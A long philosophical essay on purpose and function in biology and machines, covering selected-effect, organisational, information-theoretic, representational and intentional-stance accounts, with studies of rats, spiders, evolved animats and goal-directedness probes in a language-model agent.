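They make the same point about plants whose seeds sprout in different years, as insurance against drought. Suppose one strategy multiplies a plant's descendants by 1 in a good year and by 0.5 in a bad one, while a cautious strategy multiplies them by 0.71 in both. The cautious strategy has the lower yearly average, 0.71 against 0.75. But after one good year and one bad year, it has multiplied the descendants by about 0.504, and the other strategy by 0.5. We have to mention both kinds of year to explain why the cautious strategy spreads.

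Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, replies that a function was never the whole explanation of a trait. A full account of zebra stripes would also have to include the ancestral population, the genes involved and the available alternatives. Someone who knew the finches' complete history could work out that their aggression is for winning nesting holes, but they needn't be able to work out the history from the function. This defends the theory well as a definition, but it gives up the claim that naming a function is enough to explain a trait.

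Okasha thinks a different case is more serious. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different mating strategy. Orange males defeat blue ones, blue defeat yellow, and yellow defeat orange, as in rock, paper, scissors. The proportions keep cycling, and at any time most males use a strategy that is becoming rarer.

The selected-effect theory gives all three strategies functions, because each was advantageous at some time. Okasha thinks this is wrong. If the theory instead required a trait to be useful now, functions would appear and disappear over the cycle. His objection rests partly on an intuition about which traits have functions, the kind of assumption he criticised in Mayr and Nagel. But he also argues that while a strategy is declining, its past advantage may not explain how common it is.

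*Function, explanation, and other biological concerns*, by Matthewson and Lean, introduces eight commentaries on the original article. In one of them, *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, Dewey asks why we should single out selected effects if they are only one of several factors needed to explain a trait. In *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, Shea (2024) gives selected effects a more limited role, identifying the outcomes that natural selection has stabilised. The finches' nesting holes fit that description better than the lizards' changing fortunes.

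Christie and colleagues anticipated the reply that a function need only be part of the explanation. They warn that the heart's thump might then qualify, because doctors have saved lives by listening to it. Their four conditions seem to prevent this, since there were no silent hearts for thumping hearts to outcompete. But they also point out that a heart's pumping helps explain why that very heart still exists, without any reference to ancestors, because pumping keeps the body alive and the body keeps the heart alive.

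## Purpose as self-maintenance

Kant based his account of organisms on circular dependence, like that of a heart and a body that keep each other alive. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) he called an organism a "natural purpose", meaning a thing that is both cause and effect of itself. One of his examples was a tree, which makes the leaves that feed it and will die if it loses them too often. The tree also grows by turning outside materials into more of itself, and it produces other trees.

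One wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't make it, and a watch that has lost a wheel can't grow a new one. As Nahas explains, Kant thought that organisms and artefacts both have an intricate order that matter would be very unlikely to take on by itself. But only organisms grow, repair themselves and reproduce. A watch gets its purpose from the people who make and use it, while the parts of an organism are means and ends for one another.

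Kant nevertheless did not claim that nature contains purposes. He thought we have to judge organisms as if each part were there for the sake of the whole, because we couldn't investigate them otherwise. An anatomist who finds an unfamiliar organ, for example, asks what it is for. Kant took this to be a rule for guiding inquiry, and needing the rule doesn't show that the organ has a purpose. He denied that we could know of such a purpose as we know of mechanical causes. He also doubted that anyone would ever explain even a blade of grass by mechanical laws, as Newton had explained the motions of the planets. The biologist Ernst Haeckel later credited Darwin with providing that kind of explanation for living things.

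Kant described an organism as a whole whose parts both depend on it and maintain it. A tree produces its leaves, for example, and the leaves keep the tree alive. He cautioned that we can only judge organisms as if they had purposes, but his description doesn't depend on this caution. Even a non-human observer could strip the leaves from a tree and find out whether the tree needed them. Some philosophers have therefore proposed that having a purpose is just being part of such a circle of mutual dependence.

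### A part that maintains what maintains it

According to Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, a part of a system has a function if it meets three conditions:

1. The part helps to maintain the system's organisation.
2. That organisation produces and maintains the part.
3. The system makes several distinct structures, which help to maintain it in different ways.

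The heart meets all three. The blood it pumps takes nutrients to the cells, removes waste and steadies the body's temperature. The body grows the heart and keeps it supplied with oxygen, and it also makes lungs, kidneys and other organs that do different jobs. The heart's thump doesn't normally help maintain anything. It may do so if a doctor hears something wrong and treats the patient, but that depends on the doctor, whom the patient's body didn't produce.

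Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, describe the circle more exactly as "closure of constraints". A constraint is a structure that channels a flow of matter or energy without being part of what flows, as a pipe channels water. The heart is a constraint on the flow of blood. Each beat uses up sugar and oxygen, but not the heart itself. Over a longer period, the heart's proteins wear out, and it needs other structures to replace them. A set of constraints is closed if each one both depends on and helps maintain others in the set. For instance, the heart needs oxygen from the lungs, which need blood from the heart.

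This doesn't require backward causation, because each organ helps the other a moment later. Mossio and Bich identify an organism's goal with the conditions it needs to exist. A knife has no such goal, because cutting doesn't help the knife continue to exist.

Like Cummins's account, this one can handle the duplicate cat and Harvey's discovery, because it doesn't depend on ancestry. But the body uses up the oxygen in the blood, so oxygen isn't a constraint and has no function by this account, although Wright gave it one.

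### A flame, a hurricane and a thermostat

A candle flame also helps sustain itself. It keeps the temperature high enough for burning, turns wax into vapour, and makes hot gas rise, which draws in fresh air. A hurricane does something similar. Moist air rises from a warm sea, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, and the heat makes more air rise.

Mossio and colleagues accept that flames and hurricanes form causal circles but deny that their parts have functions. In their view, everything in a flame contributes to one overall pattern, whereas a cell makes separate structures, such as a membrane that holds in its chemicals and DNA that serves as a template for its proteins.

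A candle flame may meet this condition. It melts a pool of wax, which supplies fuel, and creates a column of rising air, which draws in oxygen. The pool and the column are in different places, and if they count as distinct structures, they have functions. A cell has far more structures than a flame, but the condition includes no threshold for how many there must be or how different they must be.

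Mossio and colleagues also hold that a causal circle of this kind is enough for teleology, even without functions. A flame would then have the goal of continuing to exist, although none of its parts would have a function. Mossio and Bich are more cautious and require a system to constrain itself, not just pass through a cycle of changes. Water passes through a cycle when it evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and returns by river, but that alone isn't self-constraint. Researchers disagree about whether flames and hurricanes constrain themselves, and Mossio and Bich say that if these systems do, teleology exists outside biology.

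A thermostat fails more clearly, because keeping a room at 20 degrees does nothing to renew its metal strip. In a hard frost, it may help a little to preserve the heating system it belongs to, since keeping the boiler running makes the pipes less likely to burst. But a factory made both the thermostat and the boiler, and neither can replace a worn part of the other. By this account, a thermostat has only a derived purpose, as does a torpedo, which destroys itself when it reaches its target.

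### A norm that no observer sets

Something can fail only relative to a standard. A person sets a thermostat's standard by choosing the temperature. Mossio and colleagues argue that an organism's own activity sets its standard, because some changes in that activity would kill the organism and others wouldn't. For example, a cat dies if its heart stops, but not if its heart sounds a little different. Any observer can check this, regardless of their values.

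A cat can lose a kidney and live, which complicates this account. Mossio and colleagues reply that the cat then maintains itself in a different way, and that the kidney was necessary to the old way. This is reasonable for kidneys. But if we describe the cat's organisation in enough detail, every hair is necessary to that exact organisation, so somebody has to decide how much detail to include.

A stopped heart is also a problem for this account, because it no longer helps to maintain anything and so seems to have no function that it could be failing to perform. In 2015 Saborido and Moreno proposed that a part malfunctions when it still contributes but doesn't respond to the body's regulation. This would apply to a weak heart that pumps but doesn't speed up when the body signals that it needs more oxygen, but it fits a stopped heart less well, because a stopped heart contributes nothing.

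Even if everyone agrees about what would end an organism, its ending need not be a failure. When a candle burns down, its flame goes out, and nobody thinks something has gone wrong. The philosopher John Searle argued that hearts have functions only because people value life. If we valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else, he wrote, the heart's function would be to thump. The philosopher Marcel Weber criticises this argument in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?* He analyses a claim about function as relating a part, its activity, a type of system and a goal state such as survival. Once somebody has specified the goal state, whether pumping contributes to it is a matter of fact. Searle's argument then bears only on the choice of survival as the goal state. On the organisational account, the reason for choosing survival is that an organism's activity can't continue unless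 the organism does.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela were not persuaded that this was enough. In the early 1970s they introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-production, for what living things do. A cell, for example, is a network of processes that makes the components, including the membrane, that keep the network going. Although this is close to Kant's description, they called living things purposeless. They argued that everything in a cell happens because of its present structure and surroundings, and that purpose appears only in the account of an observer who relates present events to later ones. Varela later came to think that a system that has to act to go on existing thereby has a purpose, and in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber he defended natural purposes. His view of purpose had changed, though he had not discovered that cells work differently.

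### Measuring what a system needs to know

Physicists have tried to make self-maintenance measurable. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines information as meaningful to a system if the system needs it to maintain its own existence. A bird's brain, for example, is correlated with countless facts about a forest, but only some of these correlations help the bird stay alive.

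They first divide the world into a system and its environment and choose a period of time. They then measure the system's "viability" at the end of that period by

*V* = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the system is in state *x*. This is the negative of its entropy, so viability is high when the system is almost certain to be in one of a few states. The reasoning is that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange an organism's atoms would make a living organism. For the bacterium *E. coli*, one estimate puts the fraction at about one in 2^46,000,000.

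Next they imagine scrambling the link between the system and its environment at the start. If *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the system starts in state *x* and the environment in state *y*, they replace it with *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*). Each state is as common as before, but knowing one no longer tells us anything about the other. The value of the information is the viability that this costs:

Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled)

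Suppose food is equally likely to be on an animal's left or right, and the animal remembers which. If it eats, it ends the day in one of 4 equally likely living states. If it doesn't, it dies and ends up in one of 1,024 equally likely dead states. With its memory intact it always eats, so its viability is −log₂ 4, or −2 bits. With its memory scrambled it eats only half the time. Each living state then has a probability of 1/8 and each dead state 1/2,048, so

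*V*(scrambled) = −(½ × 3 + ½ × 11) = −7 bits

The value of the memory is therefore −2 − (−7) = 5 bits, although the memory itself is only one bit.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how much of a system's information is meaningful by scrambling as much of it as they can without reducing the system's viability. In their computer model, food is in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle with full information about the food's location, which is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. It can eat from one place away, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle places. Treating those three as the same leaves about 1.37 bits of meaningful information.

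They also describe how the test would apply to three kinds of natural system.

| System | Period | Effect of scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks in fields | One year | Rocks swapped between fields crumble at about the same rate |
| Hurricanes over the Caribbean | One hour | Hurricanes placed over other warm water, under cool air, last about as well |
| Birds that have hidden food in a forest | One year | Birds put in other surroundings can't find their food, and more of them die |

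This separates the hurricane from the bird without counting the hurricane's distinct structures. The measure also allows for error. If a mutant bacterium senses food and swims away from it, the information has negative value because the bacterium would do better without it. *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life*, a 2023 review, points out that researchers could apply the definition to synthetic cells that are not yet alive.

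### What the investigator still has to choose

The result depends on what counts as the system. Suppose cold and mild days are equally common, and a heater runs on high on cold days and on low on mild days, so the room always ends up at 20 degrees. After scrambling, the heater sometimes runs on high on a mild day, and the room reaches 30 degrees, or on low on a cold day, and the room stays at 10. If the system is the heater alone, it has two equally likely states both before and after scrambling, so the value of the information is zero. If the system is the heater and the room together, scrambling increases the number of equally likely states from two to four, so the value is one bit.

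The heater and the room don't keep themselves in existence in either case. The measure gives them a positive value because it uses low entropy as a proxy for existence, and a steady temperature has low entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that having low entropy isn't the same as keeping one's identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. An investigator could instead measure the probability that the system is in a living state, but would need to specify which states are living, and nobody can do that even for *E. coli*.

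The effect of scrambling the birds' memories also depends on the period. It would make almost no difference over one minute, because none of the birds would starve so quickly, and no difference over two hundred years, because they would all be dead anyway.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say openly that the scientist chooses the system, the period and the starting conditions. They also suggest that the physics could determine these choices instead, through a search for those that give the largest result. Martians could carry out the same search, but they would have to agree on what to maximise. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open whether that should be the value of the information, the amount of meaningful information, or the value per bit.

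### Purposes that don't keep anyone alive

A female octopus guards her eggs without eating and usually dies around the time they hatch. In 1977 the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands of brooding octopuses. They abandoned their eggs, started eating again and lived much longer. If the standard is the mother's own survival, the glands were harming her and the operation was a cure. Her information about her eggs would have a negative value, like that of the bacterium that swims away from food, even though the bacterium is defective and she is doing what healthy octopuses do.

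People also pursue goals that have nothing to do with survival, or that threaten it. A hunger striker, for example, refuses food on purpose. Nahas objects that the organisational account explains how purposes are physically possible but takes a narrow view of what they can be. He proposes instead that an organism pursues a "way of life", made up of many goal-directed activities that fit together over its life cycle. Brooding is part of a female octopus's way of life even though it kills her. This describes animals better, but it can't serve as a definition of purpose because it relies on "pursues" and "goal-directed", which also need defining.

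Someone could reply that self-maintenance determines which things can have goals, but not what those goals are. For example, a person must be alive to go on hunger strike, but this more modest theory would need something other than self-maintenance to identify the striker's goal.

Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, deal with reproduction by treating parent and offspring as parts of one larger system. Semen does nothing to maintain the animal that makes it, but it helps to maintain this larger organisation, which outlasts either of them and goes on to make more semen. The octopus's brooding would qualify in the same way, but the hunger strike would not unless it helped the striker's family.

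### Is it really a theory about the past?

In *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, Artiga and Martínez argue that enlarging the system gives up what was distinctive about the account. A donkey's semen can't help to produce itself, because whatever it produces comes later. The larger system contains a series of donkeys in which earlier semen led to later donkeys, which made more semen. A donkey's semen therefore has its function because of what earlier semen did, which is the kind of historical explanation the account was meant to replace.

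Artiga and Martínez then extend the argument to hearts, because earlier hearts also kept the line of donkeys going, and that line produced today's hearts. They see no principled reason to explain semen by the line of donkeys but hearts by the individual donkey. They add that if the circle has to run through one and the same part, the semen of many generations would have to count as a single thing, which they call outlandish.

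Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, reply that this objection confuses the larger system with a line of ancestors. Even within one animal, they say, the heart at one moment affects the lungs at the next, which then affect the heart. We get a circle only by treating the earlier and later heart as the same part and leaving time out of the description. We can describe semen across generations the same way, and because that description also leaves out time, it doesn't make functions depend on the past.

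This reply works for a donkey that has a foal. If lightning created a duplicate donkey and it fathered a foal that later made semen, the circle would be complete, so the duplicate's semen would have a function even though the duplicate had no ancestors. On an account based on ancestors, it would have none. But most sperm never fertilise an egg, and some donkeys never breed. Their semen can have a function only because other semen completed the circle, and for a donkey without descendants that is mostly semen from the past. Artiga and Martínez are therefore right about many cases of reproduction. Their argument is less convincing for hearts, because a working heart and the body sustain each other many times an hour.

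The history they have in mind also need not meet all four conditions for a selected effect. Semen could have helped a line of donkeys to continue even if no rival donkeys ever lacked it.

### Recent work on agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, put time back into the description. A cell's enzymes and membranes act, wear out and need replacing at different speeds, so they argue that self-maintenance can only exist as something spread out over time. They also separate four conditions that they think researchers often confuse:

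- Autonomy: the system regenerates the constraints that make it up.
- Goal-directedness: its activity favours conditions in which it can continue.
- Agency: it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures.
- Open-endedness: it can change the norms and variables that determine what counts as viable for it.

López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, so stability isn't enough for agency. Agency depends on whether the system produces the standard it keeps to. They also don't think intrinsic purpose alone can separate every organism from every possible machine. They propose looking for several kinds of experimental evidence, including whether a system adjusts to a change before it arrives.

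Open-endedness could account for the hunger striker, who has come to care about a cause more than about eating, only if "viable" can come to mean serving a cause instead of staying alive. An observer can check whether the striker is alive without knowing what the striker cares about, but would have to know the cause to check whether the strike is serving it.

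## Purpose as action caused by a representation of the goal

A hunger striker may refuse food because they want a law repealed. Nobody could work out that goal from what the strike does to the striker's body, so the obvious place to look is the striker's mind. We could generalise this by defining behaviour as purposeful when something inside the system represents an outcome and helps to produce the behaviour. The goal is then the represented outcome.

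The definition requires both a representation of the goal and an action caused by that representation. A map of Paris in a drawer represents Paris but doesn't cause anyone to go there. A pebble in a shoe makes a walker limp without representing limping.

This account can handle goals that don't exist, which were a problem for feedback theories. The salmon's stream can have dried up, and the explorer's fountain of youth need not be real, as long as something inside the salmon or the explorer represents the goal.

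The definition also picks out one goal when the behaviour fits several. Tugby describes a baby who cries at night while its parents sleep. The baby might have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and nothing that happened afterwards shows which. If a representation of milk caused the crying, the goal was milk, even though nobody came.

### Wanting and believing

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield defended a version of this view in his 1976 book *Teleology*. In a review of the book, Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983) illustrate his analysis with a man who takes an antibiotic in order to cure his flu. According to Woodfield, this means that the man takes it because he wants to cure his flu and believes that an antibiotic will help. Antibiotics don't work against flu, so the example shows that an act can have a purpose it cannot achieve.

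The simple version isn't enough, because wants and beliefs can also cause accidents. Suppose a tennis player wants to lose a match and believes a double fault would do it. The thought is so unsettling that the player's hand shakes and they serve a double fault. The want and the belief caused the fault, but the player didn't serve it in order to lose. Woodfield's full analysis specifies how the want must lead to the act. Peter's want and belief must start and sustain a desire to take the antibiotic. That desire, together with the belief that the time is right, must then produce an inner state that controls the act.

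Woodfield also imagined a calf with a genetic fault that makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of a teat. Sucking the tail does the calf no good, but Woodfield thought it was still the calf's goal. Someone could reply that the calf is after milk and has mistaken the tail for a teat, but that too is a claim about what is going on inside the calf.

Plants and simple animals may have no wants or beliefs, so Woodfield allowed inner states that are only analogous to wants and beliefs. Nagel objected that this doesn't help with a tadpole growing into a frog. The inner state would have to be something in the tadpole's genes, and Nagel saw no useful sense in which genes resemble a desire or a belief. Okasha thinks Nagel was probably right about this.

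Quilici Gonzales and colleagues accepted Woodfield's analysis but thought it was incomplete, because it relies on desire and belief, which may be as puzzling as purpose. Richard Taylor's 1950 account had the same weakness.

### Mayr's program

Mayr tried to describe the inner cause without using psychology. On his account, a process is goal-directed if its direction comes from a program, which he defined as "coded or prearranged information" that controls the process and leads it toward a goal. The program contains a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using the blueprint.

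Mayr called a program "closed" if the DNA contains complete instructions, as he thought was true of most insect instincts. In an "open" program, experience can supply some of the information. For example, a gosling's program makes it follow a parent, but the gosling learns which object to treat as the parent.

Nagel found the idea of an open program obscure, and he thought Mayr's definition was too broad. When a doctor taps a patient below the knee, the leg kicks. Genes influence how the nerves responsible develop, so the kick seems to be programmed, but it doesn't seem to have a goal. Mayr replied that some reflexes do have goals, such as blinking when something approaches the eye. He thought the knee jerk might be an irrelevant property of certain nerves, like the sound of the heart. But here Mayr is distinguishing reflexes by whether they are useful, not by whether a program controls them.

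Nagel also asked why we shouldn't say that uranium has a program for radioactive decay. Mayr answered that all uranium decays according to the same laws, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique. A predictable outcome doesn't imply a program either, since a falling stone that kills someone in the mountains had no program for killing.

Nagel's main objection was that people recognise goals by watching behaviour rather than inspecting a program. Okasha replied that how we recognise a goal is a separate question from what makes it one, and this reply still stands. But Mayr said that biologists infer the program from the behaviour. If a salmon's journey home were the only evidence for its program, saying that the salmon has a program for going home would add nothing to saying that it goes home.

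Biologists can now examine genes directly, and Okasha thinks their findings count against Mayr. The genome is not a fixed set of instructions, because the activity of genes depends on their surroundings. In many turtles, for example, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female. Mayr's program was supposed to start the process, but here there is no good reason to say that the DNA starts it and the warmth of the nest does not.

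### Replacing the program with a representation

Okasha suggests keeping Mayr's idea of an inner cause but dropping the program. Goal-directed processes may all involve an inner state that represents the goal and helps to explain how the process works. The state need not be conscious. Cognitive scientists already use unconscious representations to explain how people see and move. In some animals, the state may work like a thermostat's setting.

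The proposal also covers human actions, since a conscious intention is one kind of representation. Mayr counted deliberate actions as goal-directed too, but Okasha thinks Mayr's theory can't easily explain why they are.

Okasha offers this as the most promising candidate, not as an established result. Understanding how a tadpole becomes a frog tells us nothing about how a salamander regrows a leg or a salmon finds its stream. If these processes don't all involve inner representations, Okasha thinks we should stop treating them as a natural kind.

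### Does the rat want the food?

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests for whether an animal is pursuing a goal. Both start with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. The rat may press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing brings it. Or it may press from habit, because pressing has brought food before and the sight of the lever now triggers the press.

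The first test changes how much the rat wants the food. In a common design, the experimenter makes the rat ill after it eats the food away from the lever, until it no longer likes the food. The rat then returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so it can't learn there that the food has become unpleasant. If it presses as much as before, it is acting from habit. If it presses less, it seems to be combining what it knows about the lever with its new dislike of the food.

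In the second test, the experimenter stops rewarding lever presses and rewards a different action, such as pulling a chain. The rat passes if it can learn that the food now depends on the chain.

A simple formula shows how the tests are related. Suppose the value of pressing is

value = [*P*(food | press) − *P*(food | no press)] × *w*

where *P* stands for probability and *w* is how much the rat wants the food. If a press brings food one time in five, food never comes otherwise, and *w* is 10, the value is 2. Illness can reduce *w* to zero, which makes the value zero before the rat has touched the lever again. Moving the reward to the chain makes the first probability zero, with the same result. A habit that depends only on past rewards at the lever would be as strong after the illness as before it.

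According to Okasha, Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, explain that such tests are informative because goals combine with new knowledge to guide behaviour. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury will start stretching after learning that it helps. Their example of a test is to move the water in a maze and see whether a rat stops going to the old place. This changes where the water is, not how much the rat wants it, so it is closer to Dickinson's second test, although Abel and Ho describe it as making a reward less rewarding.

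A thermostat passes something like the first test. If someone turns the dial from 20 degrees to 15, it immediately stops heating a room that is at 18. But it fails the second, because if someone connects it to a cooler instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder and never learn to stop.

Okasha thinks the second test is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a desire and a belief without being able to learn what its actions cause. He would rather ask whether the behaviour is so flexible and complex that no simpler explanation is feasible. He admits that this test is vaguer. Its result also depends on how hard someone has looked for a simpler explanation.

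The Portia spider shows how this can go wrong. When something blocks its way to its prey, it appears to study the terrain and plan a detour, which it follows even if it loses sight of the prey. Okasha, citing the psychologist Louise Barrett, reports experiments showing that the spider follows a simple visual rule, choosing its direction at each moment according to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view. The rule leads it along the most direct route, though it never works out the whole route.

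If Barrett is right, the spider has no plan, but it may still have a goal. The rule explains which way the spider turns, but it leaves open whether anything inside the spider represents the prey while the prey is out of sight.

### Looking for goals inside artificial systems

Researchers can inspect every part of an artificial system, so goals should be easier to find in one than in a spider. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures that evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations did this perfectly, and some of the creatures had only two elements between sensors and motors. Saying that they try to catch small blocks would be an accurate summary of their behaviour.

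Albantakis measures how much the inner state *M* tells an investigator about a feature *E* of the surroundings, beyond what the sensors *S* already show. In terms of uncertainty *H*, this is

*R* = *H*(*E* | *S*) − *H*(*E* | *S*, *M*)

Suppose a block is equally likely to be moving left or right, and the sensor readings are the same in both cases. An element that stores the block's previous position can reveal the direction, so *R* is 1 bit. In a similar task, larger creatures with ten inner elements reached an *R* of only about 0.6 bits. Behaviour can therefore look purposeful even when the system represents very little. Albantakis also warns that decoding information from a brain doesn't show that the brain uses it.

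Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, looked for goals in up to 1,000 small neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting numerical weights. They trained each network on one of two tasks. Both involved sorting points into two groups, but the groups' averages and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained other programs, called probes, to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. When there were enough networks for a meaningful test, the probes did no better than guessing.

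They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can do the same job. For instance, multiplying by 2 and then by 3 has the same effect as multiplying by 6 and then by 1. This fits their wider view that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. But they acknowledge the failure may be due to the kind of probe they used.

The experiment shows less than their conclusion suggests. A network's weights determine everything it does. If a network can do one task but not the other, an investigator can find out which by running it on both. If it can do both equally well, it may be impossible to tell from the weights which one it was trained to do, but that is a fact about its training, not its present abilities. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points has a goal, since it doesn't act to bring anything about.

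Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a system that does act. They gave the OpenAI language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to move one square at a time to a marked goal. Every move was on a shortest route when the grid had no walls, but only about two thirds were in the most maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference.

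Some grids contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it always collected the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from games that keys are worth having, but its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it had a second goal or was just distracted.

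The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about three quarters of the squares correctly in medium-sized grids. It tended to place the goal and the model's own position near their true locations, but not exactly on them.

The researchers could then check whether the model's wrong moves made sense on its own map, as when someone walks to where they wrongly think the station is. On average, 58 per cent of the wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. Some of these must have matched by chance, because there are only four possible moves. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the true grid slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent).

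Probes could also predict the model's next move 66 per cent of the time after it had reasoned about the problem, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. This doesn't show what caused the move, so the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with its activity on a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. Replacing the activity in a single layer of the network, at the places where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

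So the study gives good evidence that the model contains a rough record of where the goal square is, but not that this record causes its moves. Knowing where something is also differs from wanting to reach it, since a mouse can know where the cat is and want to stay away. In Woodfield's terms, the probes found something like a belief. Detecting a want would take a further test, such as telling the model to avoid the marked square and checking what changes inside it.

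### What makes an inner state a representation?

This definition assumes that we know what it is for one thing to represent another. The bend of a thermostat's metal strip carries information about the temperature, but so does the length of a railway track, and few people would say that the track represents the temperature. We could also require the system to use the information. The thermostat meets this requirement because the strip's bend switches the heater on and off.

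Even so, the strip would represent the present temperature, not the goal. Tugby reports the philosopher Frederick Adams's suggestion that the position of the dial represents the goal. The thermostat would work just as well if someone scraped the numbers off the dial, so the fact that people read the dial can't be what makes it a representation for the thermostat.

If the thermostat's dial represents 20 degrees because its position determines the temperature the room will settle at when everything works, then a bowl represents a marble's resting place, because its shape determines where the marble will settle. We can exclude the bowl by requiring the system to compare the goal with its present state. But then it is doubtful whether Watt's governor qualifies, because no separate part of it stores the set speed.

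A representation can also be wrong. If a thermostat's strip reads 5 degrees too high, we say that it misrepresents the temperature, but someone else could say that it correctly represents a temperature 5 degrees lower. The manufacturer's intentions would settle this, but only by giving the thermostat a derived purpose. For animals, many philosophers appeal to what natural selection favoured the state for. On that account, the duplicate cat, which has no ancestors, would have no representations and so no goals, even while it stalked a bird. Tugby raises a related worry that the definition may be circular, because a state's ability to be about something that doesn't exist may itself be a kind of purpose.

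It is harder still to tell whether a genome represents a goal. Cells translate stretches of DNA into proteins according to a regular code, so DNA specifies proteins in a fairly clear sense. It is much less clear that a tadpole's DNA represents a frog. A mutation may produce a frog with an extra leg. If the DNA represents a normal frog, development has gone wrong, but if it represents whatever frog it helps to produce, development has succeeded. A tadpole also doesn't seem to compare itself with a stored description of a frog. Okasha notes that philosophers have defended the idea that genes represent things, but that it is more controversial than the idea that brains do.

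The table shows how the verdicts change as we ask more of a goal representation.

| What the inner state must do | Marble and bowl | Thermostat | Rat that passes Dickinson's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help determine where the system ends up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serve as a standard for comparison with the present | No | Yes | Probably |
| Combine with newly learned facts to guide action | No | No | Yes |

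A Martian could check each of these requirements without knowing anything about human psychology. But the Martian would still have to choose which requirement a state must meet to count as a representation, and whether a thermostat has a purpose depends on that choice.

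## Purpose as what best predicts behaviour

It is hard to tell whether a thermostat or a spider represents its goal, even when we can look inside. Dennett's best-known account of goals avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on how a thing works inside. According to Dennett, a thing wants something if we can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it wants that and acts sensibly to get it.

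### Three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, we consider what a thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we have to go back to the physical stance.

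From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to notice, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. A chess player can predict this way that a computer won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so, without knowing anything about its program. An electrician told Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one, and used this idea to protect a water pump.

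Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and desires. He denies that this includes everything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but he argues that this gives us no predictive power we didn't already have, because we knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

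Dennett's test requires a goal to help us predict something better, or more easily, than we could without it. Thermostats barely pass. Dennett points out that the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about heat. If a thermostat could also detect people shivering, check the weather and buy its own fuel, it would be much harder to put to any other use, and we would have better reason to say that it had beliefs about the room.

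### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains more exactly what a good description achieves. Suppose a picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Sending the rule takes far fewer. If the printer gets nine dots wrong, we can send the rule and a list of the errors. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so the list adds only about 90 bits.

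Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which data are random if no description of them is shorter than the full record. If there is a shorter description, the data contain a real pattern, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For example, if the printer gets a quarter of the dots wrong, listing the errors one at a time takes about 2,200 bits, which is more than sending the whole picture takes. A more efficient code can specify the errors in about 730 bits, which is less than the whole picture takes, so the pattern is still there, though someone who tried only the first method might miss it.

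The philosopher James McAllister notes that Dennett also requires a real pattern to be projectable, meaning that it extends to new cases. This helps exclude goals invented to fit what has already happened.

Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour. He compares them to centres of gravity. You can't find a chair's centre of gravity by cutting the chair open, but the chair will tip over if that point isn't above the area between its legs. In the same way, a desire need not be a separate item in the brain. Fodor, by contrast, thought that beliefs are real only if they match structures in the brain.

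Dennett doesn't think desires are fictions, because people who bet on what others will do can beat chance by attributing desires to them. By contrast, he says, nobody has got rich by betting on astrological predictions, though some people have by selling astrology. He called his position "mild realism" but left it to others to decide whether it was a kind of realism.

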